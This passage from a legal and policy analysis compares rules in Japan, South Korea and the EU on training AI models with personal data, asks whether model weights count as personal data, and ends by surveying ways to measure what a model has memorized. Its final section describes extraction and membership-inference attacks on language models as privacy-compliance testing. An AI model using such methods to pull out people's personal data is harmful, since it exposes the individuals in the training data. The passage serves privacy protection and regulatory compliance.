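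Members of the Diet raised this problem. 渡邉's earlier report on the debates, *令和8年改正個人情報保護法案 国会審議状況のご報告* (2026), records an expert witness's warning that training a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) does not anonymize the data, and that someone might recover the data or infer who was in it. The government answered that the risk was extremely low because statistical work must generalize data even further than the Act requires for pseudonymized and anonymous data. This answer describes what the law requires of developers, but it is not evidence that training meets the requirement.

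In other answers, the government said that a developer which had processed the data as necessary and taken reasonable technical measures would not automatically be in breach, or liable to a fine, if some link to individuals survived through rare combinations of facts, unstructured data or membership inference. Anyone who deliberately recovered the data would be acquiring it improperly. If a model leaked data, the PPC would look at what the developer had done to prevent it. That is fair to a careful developer, but it gives no remedy to the caller whose address the model still outputs. As 渡邉 summarizes them, the answers deal with liability and do not settle whether the developer must repair or withdraw the model.

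The government also accepted that no general technique can prove that a model has completely erased the personal data it learned, but it declined to require advance review or outside audits. The upper house's committee asked in an attached resolution that safeguards account for the risk that a model will identify people or infer sensitive facts about them. The resolution does not bind developers, though it should influence the PPC's rules. 渡邉 advises companies to test their models for such leaks now and keep the results.

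### What a person can demand

Article 35 of the Act lets people ask a company to stop using their data, erase it or stop passing it on. The secretariat's paper divides these requests between the parties, so a customer would ask the phone company to stop sharing the calls and the developer to erase them or stop using them.

A customer normally needs a ground for these requests, such as a breach of the Act or the fact that the company no longer needs the data. Sharing under the exception is lawful, so a customer who merely dislikes it may have no ground. The amendment generally removes this requirement for people under 16 and for people whose facial features a company has converted into identification codes. An ordinary call recording is not that kind of biometric data. Baker McKenzie, in a 2026 note on the bill, mentions exceptions to the rule for people under 16, for example where a guardian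 consented when the company collected the data.

Once training has ended, the customer can argue that the developer no longer needs the transcript, which it should then delete even without a request. Getting the data removed from the model's weights is harder. The sharing was allowed on the premise that the model is a statistic, and if that is true, the model is not personal data and Article 35 does not apply to it. A customer who got the model to recite their call could argue that the weights contain their data and that the exception never applied. Few people will have that evidence, and, as in South Korea, many will not know that a company used their data.

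### Judging a project before or after it starts

Japan's Diet decided that statistical work as a whole was worth allowing, so nobody judges the public benefit of each project. A furniture shop could use the exception to learn which sofas sell, as long as the result didn't describe any individual. South Korea's regulator, by contrast, weighs each project's aim and risk before training.

Japan requires prior approval for some other uses of data. Under a separate statute on medical data, only certified operators may handle patients' records for research and development. Critics in the Diet objected that the new exception lets uncertified companies receive similar records under looser conditions. The government replied that requiring certification would create a barrier to entry and defeat the purpose of encouraging data use. But a parallel amendment creates such a barrier for companies that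 want data held by national government bodies (Ochiai, 2026, *Japan's 2025–2026 reforms of health data, AI and clinical research*).

| | South Korea's exception | Japan's statistical exception | Japan's scheme for government data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The regulator | The companies | The responsible minister, with the PPC's view |
| When | Before training | Before sharing, with the PPC checking later | Before the data is released |
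| Main question | Are the aim and the risk acceptable? | Does the result describe individuals? | Does the plan fit official guidelines? |
| Evidence | Application and, where required, a risk assessment | The companies' own records and public notice | Business plan |

Self-assessment is quicker than prior approval, and it spares the regulator from reviewing thousands of harmless projects. But if the PPC discovers a year later that a developer misjudged the risk, the model has already been trained on the calls, and according to the government, nobody can prove that their influence has been removed. A regulator that refuses permission beforehand avoids this problem.

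A regulator that approves a model before training can read a forecast of what the model will memorize, but it cannot test whether data can be extracted, because the model does not exist yet. A Japanese developer will have the finished model, so the PPC could use its forthcoming rules to require an extraction test before release, with the result published on the same page as the names of the parties.

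## Finding a legal basis in the European Union

The EU has no single exception like South Korea's or Japan's. A developer there needs one of the GDPR's six legal bases. If it collected the data for another purpose, it must also satisfy purpose limitation, and if the data includes health details or other sensitive data, it needs an exception from Article 9, which otherwise forbids the use. The AI Act, the EU's main statute on artificial intelligence, contains two further narrow permissions, and legislators are negotiating an amendment that would add provisions on AI development to the GDPR. Suppose the phone company now operates in the EU.

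### Tasks that a law assigns

Article 6(1)(e) of the GDPR lets a controller use personal data when it needs the data for a task in the public interest or under official authority. EU or national law must set out the task. A public health institute whose founding statute requires it to monitor infectious diseases could rely on this basis to train a model that spots outbreaks in doctors' reports. The statute need not mention AI, because recital 45, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, allows a single law to be the basis for several operations. The institute must still show that it needs the model for its task and needs personal data to train it.

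A law can also give a public-interest task to a private body, such as the professional associations the recital mentions. Companies rarely qualify because few laws give them such a task, and no legislature has required the phone company to build a fraud detector. If a telecoms statute required operators to screen calls for fraud, the company could rely on that statute, probably as a legal obligation under Article 6(1)(c). A member state that wanted something like South Korea's exception could try to create one this way, sector by sector, as long as each law was proportionate to its aim.

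### Legitimate interests

Most private developers use Article 6(1)(f), legitimate interests, which public authorities cannot use when performing their tasks. The EDPB's final *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) set three conditions for relying on this basis, all of which the controller must satisfy. The controller should document its assessment before it starts processing the data.

The phone company must first have a legitimate interest, meaning one that is lawful, clearly articulated, and present and effective. It should meet this requirement easily, since the GDPR's recitals name fraud prevention as a legitimate interest. Describing the same project as "improving our AI" would make its case much weaker.

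The company must also need the personal data. It fails this test if it could reasonably achieve its aim just as effectively in a way that intrudes less on people's rights. The pilot it might run for a South Korean application would also provide evidence on this point. If coded transcripts worked about as well as the originals, that would count against using the originals.

Finally, the company weighs its interest against those of the people in the data, considering the impact on them, what they could reasonably expect, and any measures that reduce the impact. Customers who heard that the company records calls to settle disputes may not expect it to train a model on the recordings, though a fraud detector would probably surprise them less than an advertising tool. The employees on the line and the neighbours whom customers mention have interests too. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise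 text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a February draft from the institution in which national governments negotiate EU laws, lists factors that might count in the controller's favour, including a benefit to society, an unconditional right to object, and technical measures to prevent regurgitation, in which a model repeats its training text.

A public benefit therefore helps, but the company doesn't have to show one. It could train a sales assistant on the same legal basis if the assistant passed the test, whereas South Korea's regulator would probably refuse the project.

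Because the company is reusing recordings, it also has to check under Article 6(4) whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one. The factors are the link between the purposes, the context in which it collected the data, the nature of the data, the consequences for people, and the safeguards. The detector's purpose is plausibly compatible, since the company records calls to settle disputes and some of those disputes are about fraud. No regulator approves any of this beforehand, but the company keeps its written assessment, and a data protection authority may ask for it later.

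A developer with no customers of its own often collects text from the web instead. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a July consultation draft, apply the same three conditions to private companies that scrape the web. They recommend that a developer define precisely what it will collect, leave out sites that clearly oppose scraping, and filter the data again afterwards. The developer might not have to inform each person if that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

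### Sensitive data and research

Legitimate interests do not lift the ban on using sensitive data, and the ban can apply to a dataset that is almost entirely ordinary. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that when a controller collects data as a block and cannot separate the items, the ban applies if even one item is sensitive and no exception applies. A training set of 2,000,000 calls could therefore fall under the ban because a few hundred customers mention a medical operation.

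Explicit consent would solve the problem, but asking everyone is what the company hoped to avoid. Three other exceptions in Article 9(2) concern the public interest:

- Point (g) covers reasons of substantial public interest.
- Point (i) covers public health, such as defence against cross-border disease or the safety of medicines and medical devices.
- Point (j) covers archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research, and statistics.

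All three depend on an EU or national law that contains safeguards, so the controller has to find a law that covers its project. A health authority or a public hospital will often find one. Companies have the best chance with point (j), provided national law lets them use the exception, because private bodies can do research.

Article 89 also applies to research. The controller must use no more data than the research needs, replace direct identifiers with codes where the work allows it, and use data that no longer identifies anyone if that is enough. National law may then limit people's rights of access, correction and objection where those rights would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. If the same work also serves another purpose, these exceptions cover only the research. The phone company could not rely on them for its daily fraud checks just because it also published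 a study of scammers' language.

The GDPR's articles do not define scientific research, but the pending amendment might. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, describes a definition in the Council's May draft that would require autonomous and independent work, recognized methods, and verifiable and transparent results. The phone company might not meet the transparency requirement, because it has good reason to keep its test results from scammers.

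### The AI Act's sandbox for public-interest projects

Article 59 of the AI Act is the closest thing in EU law to South Korea's exception. It applies inside an AI regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme in which developers build and test systems with an authority's guidance. A developer in the sandbox may train on personal data that someone lawfully collected for another purpose. The Act's recitals tie the permission to Articles 6(4) and 9(2)(g) of the GDPR, so it can cover sensitive data as well. All ten conditions must hold:

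1. The developer builds the system to safeguard a substantial public interest in at least one of five areas: public safety and health; the environment and climate; sustainable energy; the safety and resilience of transport, critical infrastructure and networks; or the quality of public administration and services.
2. It needs the data to meet one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and anonymous, synthetic or other non-personal data would not do.
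3. It monitors the work for high risks to the people in the data, and can reduce those risks promptly or stop.
4. It keeps the data in a separate, protected environment under its own control, which only authorized people can enter.
5. It shares the original data only as data protection law allows, and shares no personal data created in the sandbox with anyone outside.
6. The work leads to no decisions or measures that affect the people in the data, and leaves their data protection rights intact.
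7. It secures the data, and deletes it when its participation ends or the retention period runs out.
8. It keeps logs of its use of the data for as long as it takes part, unless another law provides otherwise.
9. It keeps a full account of how and why it trained, validated and tested the system, together with the results.
10. The authorities publish a short summary of the project and its expected results, leaving out sensitive operational data from police, border and asylum bodies.

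Police forces that want to use the sandbox for criminal investigations also need a specific law. Article 59 does not override laws that forbid any reuse of particular data.

Private companies can apply, but the requirement about high-risk systems will exclude many of them. That category mainly covers systems in sensitive fields such as hiring, credit, education and medical devices, and the Act sets standards for their accuracy, data quality and human oversight. A hospital group that needs patients' scans to make a diagnostic tool accurate enough for those standards can meet the condition. The phone company probably can't, because the Act expressly leaves the detection of financial fraud off its high-risk list. The company may therefore have no high-risk requirement to satisfy, even if its detector protects many people.

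Article 59 also depends on a sandbox being available. The Act originally required every member state to have one by 2 August 2026. SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* reports that the Council wanted to postpone the deadline to 2 December 2027 when it negotiated this year's amendment. A developer should check what its own country has opened before planning around Article 59.

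### What deletion leaves in the model

The deletion condition covers any personal data that the developer uses in the sandbox, but does not mention model weights. Developers join sandboxes to build systems they can use afterwards. For example, a hospital group might train a language model on 40,000 scan reports, erase the reports on the day its participation ends, and put the model into service. It would meet the condition if the weights contained no personal data.

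If the model can reproduce a patient's report, then on the best reading of Article 59 the group has not deleted all the personal data it should have, because the weights still hold some. The weights also look like personal data created in the sandbox, which the group may not share outside it, so giving the model to another hospital would be a second breach. Whether a particular model contains personal data depends on the EDPB's test for anonymous models. The sharing ban (condition 5) may matter more than the deletion rule, because the developer has to consider it before the model leaves the sandbox.

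The group can't retrain once it has erased the reports, so before its participation ends it should test whether anyone can extract them from the model. The rule on logs requires the group to keep them only during its participation, so a patient who asks a year later whether the model learned from their scan may get no answer.

### Sensitive data for correcting bias

The AI Act's other permission is meant to help developers find unfair treatment, because they often can't tell whether a system treats a group unfairly without knowing who belongs to it. Suppose the phone company tests its detector on 10,000 genuine calls, of which 300 come from people whose speech a stroke has affected. The detector wrongly flags 97 of the other 9,700 calls, or 1 per cent, and 12 of the 300, or 4 per cent. The company needs health data to find this difference, because the overall rate of 1.09 per cent would hide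 it.

Until July 2026, Article 10(5) of the AI Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data for this purpose. An amendment then moved the rule to a new Article 4a, which, according to Barczentewicz, also covers other AI systems and models, as well as deployers, the organizations that use a system. The Commission had proposed a looser standard than strict necessity, but according to SCL, the Council restored strict necessity, and the final text kept it. The rule relies on Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR, and the AI Act is the law that point (g) requires.

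The safeguards carry over from the old rule. The developer must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not reveal or correct the bias. It must limit reuse, control and record access, keep the data from other parties, and explain in its records why it needed the data. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

That last duty is easier to meet if the phone company uses the 300 calls only to measure error rates, because the weights stay the same and deleting the calls removes everything. If it then trains the detector on those calls to bring the 4 per cent down, the calls change the weights, and deleting the files doesn't undo that. A company that can fix the problem by changing the threshold at which the detector raises an alarm should do that instead.

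### The Digital Omnibus and the GDPR

The Commission published two proposals under the name Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. The first is now law and added Article 4a to the AI Act. The second, which would amend the GDPR and other laws, is still in negotiation. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* describes the second proposal's AI provision as letting companies rely on legitimate interests to train or operate AI systems, subject to conditions.

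That provision was a new Article 88c. It would have given developers a clearer legal basis, but required them to limit the data they used, tell people more about the training, guard against disclosure of data left in the model, and give everyone an unconditional right to object, without the personal reasons that the ordinary right requires. The Commission also proposed Article 9(2)(k), a new exception for sensitive data that ends up in a training set or model although the developer does not need it, such as the information about customers' operations in the phone company's data. A new Article 9(5) would require the developer to try to avoid such data and remove any it finds. If removal would take disproportionate effort, the developer would have to protect the data instead.

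In a joint opinion in February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, saw no need for Article 88c, because controllers can already rely on legitimate interests for AI. They accepted an exception for sensitive data in principle, but wanted the articles to limit it to incidental and residual data. They also opposed the Commission's narrower definition of personal data, and White reports that their opposition supported the member states' decision to keep the old one.

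At first the Council went further than the opinion. A compromise text of 15 April explicitly opposed Article 88c, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Barczentewicz writes that by the text of 21 May, the statement that AI development may count as a legitimate interest remained only in a recital. The text also no longer included the unconditional right to object or the duty of enhanced transparency.

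The removal of the provision, described as definitive, lasted about five months. Ireland took over the Council's presidency in July. In September, ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by European teachers' unions, condemned a leaked Irish draft that restored the provision as Article 88bis. On 21 October, the member states adopted a negotiating position that included Article 88bis, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

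*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the fullest account of the new text, which lets controllers rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI and keeps the balancing test. Safeguards and the ordinary right to object apply to any use of personal data for AI, whatever the legal basis. The sensitive-data exception covers only leftover data that nobody set out to collect.

A new Article 25a on pseudonymized data could matter as much to the phone company. If the company sent coded transcripts to a developer who could not identify the callers, the transcripts would not count as personal data for that developer. They would become personal data again if the developer passed them to someone who could identify the callers. A contractor working for the phone company would remain under the GDPR. The company would have to be confident that callers could not be identified from what they said,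 even with their names removed.

None of this is law, so a company that trains a model this winter has to comply with the GDPR as it stands. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, though the German objections he describes concern cookies and the lack of an impact assessment, not AI training. The Parliament, where two committees share the file, expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the final negotiations can start only after that. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. In October, Ströbele Romero (2026) found in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the camps were still far apart.

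### When removal takes disproportionate effort

The sensitive-data exception is unusual in addressing data that remains in a model's weights. The Council's February text gives an example of disproportionate effort: removing data that the model has memorized would require re-engineering the model. In that case, the developer must make sure that the data does not shape outputs or reach third parties. The threshold has since changed. The May text set it at removal that is impossible or "manifestly disproportionate" and required the developer to document the process, while Cornelißen describes the October version as applying where removal is not technically possible.

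The result could depend on how a regulator counts the effort. Suppose that retraining the fraud detector costs €300,000 and the company discovers in November that the model can repeat one customer's account of an operation. Retraining for that customer alone looks disproportionate. But if the company retrains every January anyway, leaving one transcript out of the next run costs almost nothing, and the company needs to protect the data for only two months until then. If it finds 600 such passages, one retraining removes them all for €500 each. On the fairest reading, the clause lets the company delay removing the data but not keep it permanently. The February recital supports this reading because it calls for measures throughout the life of the system, but the drafts do not state it explicitly.

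Developers can also create this excuse themselves, because the harder a model is to change, the more easily its owner can call removal disproportionate. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a think-tank report supported by Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and others, argues that developers must build compliance with the right to erasure into a model's design. It recommends framing the sequence of avoiding, removing and protecting data as a duty that lasts for the model's whole life.

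Protection without removal would in practice mean an output filter or something like it. Anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the filter, so a company that relies on the clause could hardly publish them. The clause is also narrow. It covers only sensitive data that the developer does not need, and the May text excluded data that users enter as prompts. It does not cover a memorized home address, or health data in a model whose purpose is diagnosis.

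### Whether AI needs its own provision

Supporters mainly want certainty. CERRE credits Article 88c with removing doubt that has held back European developers, but criticizes the vague phrase "where appropriate" and the undefined term "operation" of AI. In September the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) argued that a recital would not give businesses enough certainty and that national authorities might interpret it differently. Barczentewicz argues that Article 88c was a bargain in which developers got a clear legal basis and individuals got an unconditional right to object, and that the May text removed both.

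In *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" for AI companies* (2026), the privacy campaign group noyb objects that any use of data "in the context of AI" would become lawful almost automatically, including use of data that people entered decades ago. The group expects large American companies to gain most because they hold the most data. Kitson (2026), in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*, reports that 64 per cent of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish financial services opposed letting organizations use personal data for AI without consent. The sample is small and covers one industry, but the opposition is notable because the respondents' employers might benefit from such use.

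noyb overstates the legal effect if Cornelißen is right that the balancing test survives. The phone company would still have to show that it needs the calls and that its interest outweighs its customers'. Article 88bis would settle only that developing AI can be a legitimate interest, which the EDPB already accepts. On that reading, industry is also hoping for too much. But noyb is right that the listed safeguards add nothing, since the right to object and the duty to take technical measures already apply. The Council has restored the developers' half of the bargain that Barczentewicz describes without the other half. If the Parliament accepts Article 88bis, it should insist on the unconditional right to object, which the phone company could honour cheaply by asking customers before training.

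None of the drafts requires a public benefit. A company could rely on Article 88bis for an advertising model as readily as for a fraud detector, and the balancing test would be the only basis for treating the two differently.

| Route | Who can use it | What it lifts | What remains owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 6(1)(e) | Bodies with a task set by law | Need for consent | Proof of necessity; right to object; an exception for sensitive data |
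| GDPR Article 6(1)(f) | Mostly private controllers | Need for consent | Documented three-part test; purpose check; right to object; an exception for sensitive data |
| GDPR Article 9(2)(g) and (i) | Those whom a specific law covers | Ban on sensitive data | A legal basis under Article 6; the law's safeguards |
| GDPR Article 9(2)(j) with Article 89 | Researchers, archives and statisticians under a specific law | Ban on sensitive data | A legal basis under Article 6; minimal data, coded or anonymous where possible |
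| AI Act Article 59 | Sandbox participants in five areas | Purpose limitation; ban on sensitive data | Ten conditions, including deletion at the end |
| AI Act Article 4a | Developers and deployers checking for bias | Ban on sensitive data | A legal basis under Article 6; strict necessity; deletion after correction |
| Draft Articles 88bis and 9(2)(k), not in force | Any AI developer | Doubt about legitimate interests; ban on leftover sensitive data | Balancing test; right to object; removal, or protection where removal is not feasible |

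## Deciding whether a trained model counts as personal data

A customer's right to deletion applies to the model's weights only if they contain personal data about her. If the weights are anonymous, the phone company only has to delete her four transcripts. If they are not, it also has to deal with her data in the model. It then needs a legal basis for keeping the model, has to consider the weights when someone asks for a copy of their data, and may have to report a theft of the weights as a personal data breach. The company should decide whether the weights are personal data before the first of its 1,000 yearly requests arrives.

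### Hamburg's case for anonymity

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper by the data protection authority of the German state of Hamburg (HmbBfDI), sets out the case for anonymity in detail. It covers only the language model, not the chatbot or other software around it.

The HmbBfDI's argument starts with tokens, the short pieces into which software cuts text. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which identifies anyone. Training then adjusts the weights to reflect how tokens relate to each other. In some contexts, for example, "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does (as in *Mühe*, German for "effort"). The HmbBfDI considers this a fact about the German language, not about Mia Müller.

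Information must *relate* to a person to be personal data. The EU's Court of Justice had found such a link in IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. According to the HmbBfDI, each of these points to a particular person or to something that belongs to them, whereas tokens and the relationships between them do not.

The authority knew that researchers had recovered training text from some models, but it doubted that this changed the legal position, for three reasons. A model can produce a true statement by coincidence. An attacker needs the training data, which developers rarely publish, to tell recovered text from invented text. The Court disregards ways of identifying people that the law prohibits or that take disproportionate effort, and an attack on a model might fall into both categories.

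It followed that storing a model is not processing personal data, and that people can exercise their rights only over an AI system's inputs and outputs. If the fraud detector output a customer's address, the customer could have that output erased but could not make the company change the weights, which might produce the address again.

The Hamburg authority has apparently given up this position. In May 2025 a consumer organization asked a court in Cologne to stop Meta from training its models on Facebook and Instagram posts, and the judges heard the Hamburg commissioner. Pesch, a law professor, reports in *AI hot mess* that the commissioner abandoned the 2024 view at the hearing. This account relies on two people who attended, one of them from the consumer organization's side. The official minutes record only that the authority made a statement. The argument still needs an answer because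 any developer can make it.

### The EDPB's test

The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, adopted five months after the Hamburg paper, rejects the idea that weights are anonymous by nature. Training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and someone may be able to extract it even though its mathematical form looks nothing like the original.

Some models are clearly not anonymous because they are designed to provide personal data from the training set. The EDPB's example is a model tuned on one person's recordings to imitate their voice. The same would be true of an assistant that the phone company trained to tell staff what a named customer had called about.

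Any other model is anonymous only if both of these are insignificantly likely, for every person whose data went into training:

- someone extracts personal data about that person directly from the model, including by methods that work only with some probability
- someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether they meant to or not

"Insignificant" does not mean zero. The controller has to consider all the means that it or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account cost, time, available technology and any extra information that would help to identify people. The second condition weakens the Hamburg argument about attacks, because an employee could get a stranger's address by asking an ordinary question, without attacking the model.

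The opinion is guidance for national authorities, not a court ruling, but it puts the burden of showing that a model is anonymous on the developer. Authorities should expect most models to need a thorough evaluation. If an authority cannot confirm from the documentation that the developer took effective measures to make the model anonymous, it can find a breach of the duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted a record from the model. The EDPB's July 2026 draft on web scraping also warns that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model, which assumes that a model can contain such data.

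In July 2025, France's regulator, the CNIL (2025), announced guidance based on the view that the GDPR often applies to models trained on personal data. The English version, *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (CNIL, 2026), requires an analysis of every such model. It lists warning signs, including names or exact addresses in the data, rare or repeated records, many parameters relative to the amount of training data, and a model that generates text. A model with none of these signs may still fall under the GDPR. In most cases the developer must then attack its own model, starting with the easiest methods.

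### Whether fragments can relate to a person

The Hamburg argument about tokens would also rule out written addresses as personal data, since single letters identify nobody either. An address is personal data because of the order of its letters, and a model can store an order too. Suppose a customer read out her sister's ten-digit phone number in all four of her calls. Even someone who knew the first four digits would have one chance in a million of guessing the other six. If the model, given the opening of the call, assigns a probability of 0.9 to each correct digit in turn, it produces the whole number in about 35 per cent of attempts (0.9 to the power of ten). General knowledge of German or English doesn't make that number likely, so the weights must hold information about it.

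The HmbBfDI's view that a model contains no personal data is right for most of what a model learns, such as that "ller" often follows "Mü". It was also right that no key can turn the weights back into the complete training set, as a key can with an encrypted file. But a deletion request concerns one person's data, and recovering just one of that person's calls is enough to breach their privacy.

Information can relate to a person without being an identifier. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a consultation draft from July, the link can be through the information's content, purpose or effect, and some processing may be needed to reveal it. For example, a customer's address memorized by a model relates to the customer through its content.

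Coincidence is a more serious objection, and the draft includes a way to test for it. The assessor compares what someone can infer from data produced with and without a person's records. Suppose the detector, given a customer's name and village, answers "47 Mill Lane". If most of the village lives on Mill Lane, a model trained without her calls might also name the street by generalizing about the village, but nothing in its training data would favor 47. If only the model trained on her calls gives the number, its weights relate to her. The company cannot retrain once per customer, but it could train a single comparison model without the calls of 5,000 customers and check all of them against it.

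Copyright courts have faced a similar question, though their rulings are only an analogy here. In November 2025 a Munich court held that song lyrics were physically fixed in OpenAI's models because simple prompts reproduced them. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the court rejected the defence that the model merely strings likely words together, which resembles the Hamburg argument. The same court ruled against the music generator Suno in July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*. An English judge, by contrast, held that the weights of Stability AI's image model had never stored a copy of the works. But Taylor Wessing (2025) points out that the claimant, Getty, had neither alleged nor proved that the weights had memorized any of its images, so the rulings conflict less than they seem to.

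The analogy also has limits. A model can disclose health data without copying any text, for example by stating in new words that a named customer had heart surgery in May. It can also reproduce a memorized nursery rhyme, which is copying but discloses no personal data.

### Whose ability to extract the data counts

The HmbBfDI was thinking of an average user, who lacks the skill to attack a model. *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), by the law firm VISCHER, also ties the answer to particular people, namely those who write the prompts and those who see the output. The Court of Justice gave this approach some support in September 2025, when it accepted that data can be personal for one organization and anonymous for another. The case concerned coded data that an EU banking authority had passed to a consultant. Chiara's *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to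 EU Data Protection* (2025) analyses the judgment.

The relative approach does not help the phone company much. Its engineers have the weights, the transcripts and the customer database, so they can extract a record and check whether it is real. The EDPB's draft keeps contractors under the GDPR, as the Council's Article 25a does for coded transcripts. The draft would judge an independent buyer by the buyer's own means, though these means include hiring a specialist.

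Under the draft, the company can assume that attackers will obey the law unless there is evidence of a real risk, such as weak enforcement, poor security or earlier break-ins at similar firms. A ban in a contract does not count as a legal prohibition, and the EDPB warns against relying on an attacker's lack of motive. It also expects AI agents to make attacks cheaper and quicker, so it will probably become harder to argue that extraction takes disproportionate effort. A model that does not count as personal data today may therefore do so later, which matters most for published weights because the company cannot recall them.

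Who can access the model still matters. The EDPB accepts that an internal model may need less testing than one open to the public. The CNIL goes further. Even if a model counts as personal data, it says, the *use* of a system containing that model can fall outside the GDPR, provided that users cannot reach the weights and attacks on the whole system fail. An output filter might therefore mean that a partner firm that only receives fraud alerts has no data protection duties for whatever the model has memorized. The phone company would still have those duties because it holds the weights, and a customer's right to deletion would still apply to them.

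South Korea's PIPC may end up with a similar test. The standard of anonymity in its 2022 proposal on hard-to-delete data is close to the European one, so a Korean court applying it to weights would probably also have to consider whether personal data can be extracted from them. The PIPC's order against Alipay does not show which test it would use, because a regulator can punish unlawful use of data without deciding whether the weights contain any.

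### What one extractable record does

The EDPB's test covers every person in the training data, so a model that fails it for one person is not anonymous. Its anonymization draft applies similar reasoning to datasets that mix personal and anonymous records. Unless the holder handles the two parts separately, the whole dataset counts as containing personal data. Nobody can separate one customer's influence from the rest of a model's weights, so if even one call can be extracted, the entire model falls under the GDPR.

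However, the attacker must be able to tell which result is correct. The draft gives the example of someone who tries to infer the salaries of everyone in a large organization and gets one employee's right, but cannot tell which one. That does not identify anyone. By the same reasoning, if the fraud detector yields 10,000 addresses and one is real, this may not be a disclosure if they all look equally plausible. But if the model returns the same address in 90 attempts out of 100 and varies all the others, the attacker knows which one to believe.

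Applying a whole statute to a model because of one address has narrower consequences than it may seem, because each person can demand the erasure only of data about themselves. If tests find the records of 12 out of 500,000 customers in the weights, those 12 can ask the company to deal with the model, while the others have nothing in it to erase as far as anyone knows. The tests may have missed some records, since, as the EDPB notes, passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks it included. The CNIL adds that the level of protection should depend on the kind of data that can come out.

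### The phone company's model and its file

The company's model shows most of the CNIL's warning signs. The transcripts contain names and addresses, some customers repeat the same details in every call, and the model has a billion weights for about 6 gigabytes of training text. It also writes summaries, which can reproduce memorized sentences. Unless tests show otherwise, the company should treat the weights as personal data.

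A separate detector that outputs only a fraud score would be more likely to count as anonymous. Its scores could still reveal whose calls it was trained on, because models are often more confident about records they have seen. In one of the CNIL's examples, a model that predicts lung cancer from pollution needs attack tests simply because some areas have few patients in the data.

If the company wants to claim that either model is anonymous, it should hold the following papers, which combine what the EDPB and the CNIL ask for:

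1. The data protection impact assessment, or the reasons for not doing one, with any advice from the company's data protection officer.
2. A record of the training data: which calls it chose, what it filtered out, and why coded transcripts would not have been enough.
3. A record of the training: how it removed duplicates, how it checked that the model had not fitted individual calls too closely, how much data it used per parameter, and whether it used differential privacy, a method that adds noise to limit the effect of any one record.
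4. A list of possible attackers, from a curious employee to a thief with a copy of the weights, and what each could do.
5. Code reviews or audits showing that engineers built the planned safeguards.
6. Test reports stating who attacked the model, when, by which methods and with what results. The EDPB names attempts to make the model repeat its training text, membership inference, and reconstruction of records, among others.
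7. The warnings it gave to anyone who received the model about the risks that remain.
8. Dates for repeating the analysis, and the results each time.

None of these papers is enough on its own to decide whether the model counts as personal data. The company should run the tests in item 6 before it destroys the transcripts, because without them it will struggle to tell whether a call the model produces is real or invented.

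A company that wrongly concludes its model is not personal data is not automatically at fault. If it tested carefully and someone later extracts a call using a new technique it could not have foreseen, the CNIL may accept that it did its job, as long as it responds properly. It must document the breach, notify the regulator within 72 hours if people are at risk, and tell those people if the risk is high. In a serious case, the CNIL may still require it to retrain or withdraw the model. A company that treats the weights as personal data from the start still has to keep records and secure the model, but its legal position does not rest on the assumption that calls can never be extracted.

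## Measuring how much personal data a model has memorized

The phone company can measure how much its model has memorized as long as it still has the transcripts. Testers have four main methods.

| Method | What the tester needs | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a real record | The training data | The model can finish the record from its opening |
| Searching free output | Access to the model and a copy of the data to check against | Someone without the data can get personal details out |
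| Planting invented records | Control of the training run | How readily this way of training stores a secret |
| Membership inference | The record in question and, for the strongest tests, many comparison models | The record was probably in the training data |

### Completing a real record

The tester gives the model the opening of a passage from the training data and checks whether it produces the rest. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) compared the next 50 tokens, about 25 English words, with the original and counted only exact matches. Some passages are so predictable that a model can finish them without having seen them, so the study also tested GPT-2, an older OpenAI model trained on different text. On a sample deliberately filled with often-repeated passages, GPT-2 finished about 6 per cent, while a model of similar size whose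 training data included the passages finished 40 per cent.

The phone company could use the comparison model, trained without 5,000 customers' calls, as its baseline. It should also look for much shorter strings, because an address may take ten tokens and a diagnosis only two. Its engineers can cut each transcript just before a name, address, phone number or illness and check whether the model produces that detail next.

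Testing a model only once per record can miss data it has memorized, because chat software usually picks at random among the likelier next tokens, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Many tests take the most probable token at every step, which always gives the same answer. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, compared the two approaches on 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron that were in the training data of Pythia 2.8B, an open model. Taking the most probable token recovered 1.3 per cent of the emails, while unlimited random attempts recovered 9.04 per cent.

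The fixed method can fail because of a single token. In one of their examples, from a larger Pythia model, the true token was only the second most probable at one step, so the fixed method produced a different token and never returned to the original text. Random selection produced the whole passage in 16.2 per cent of answers.

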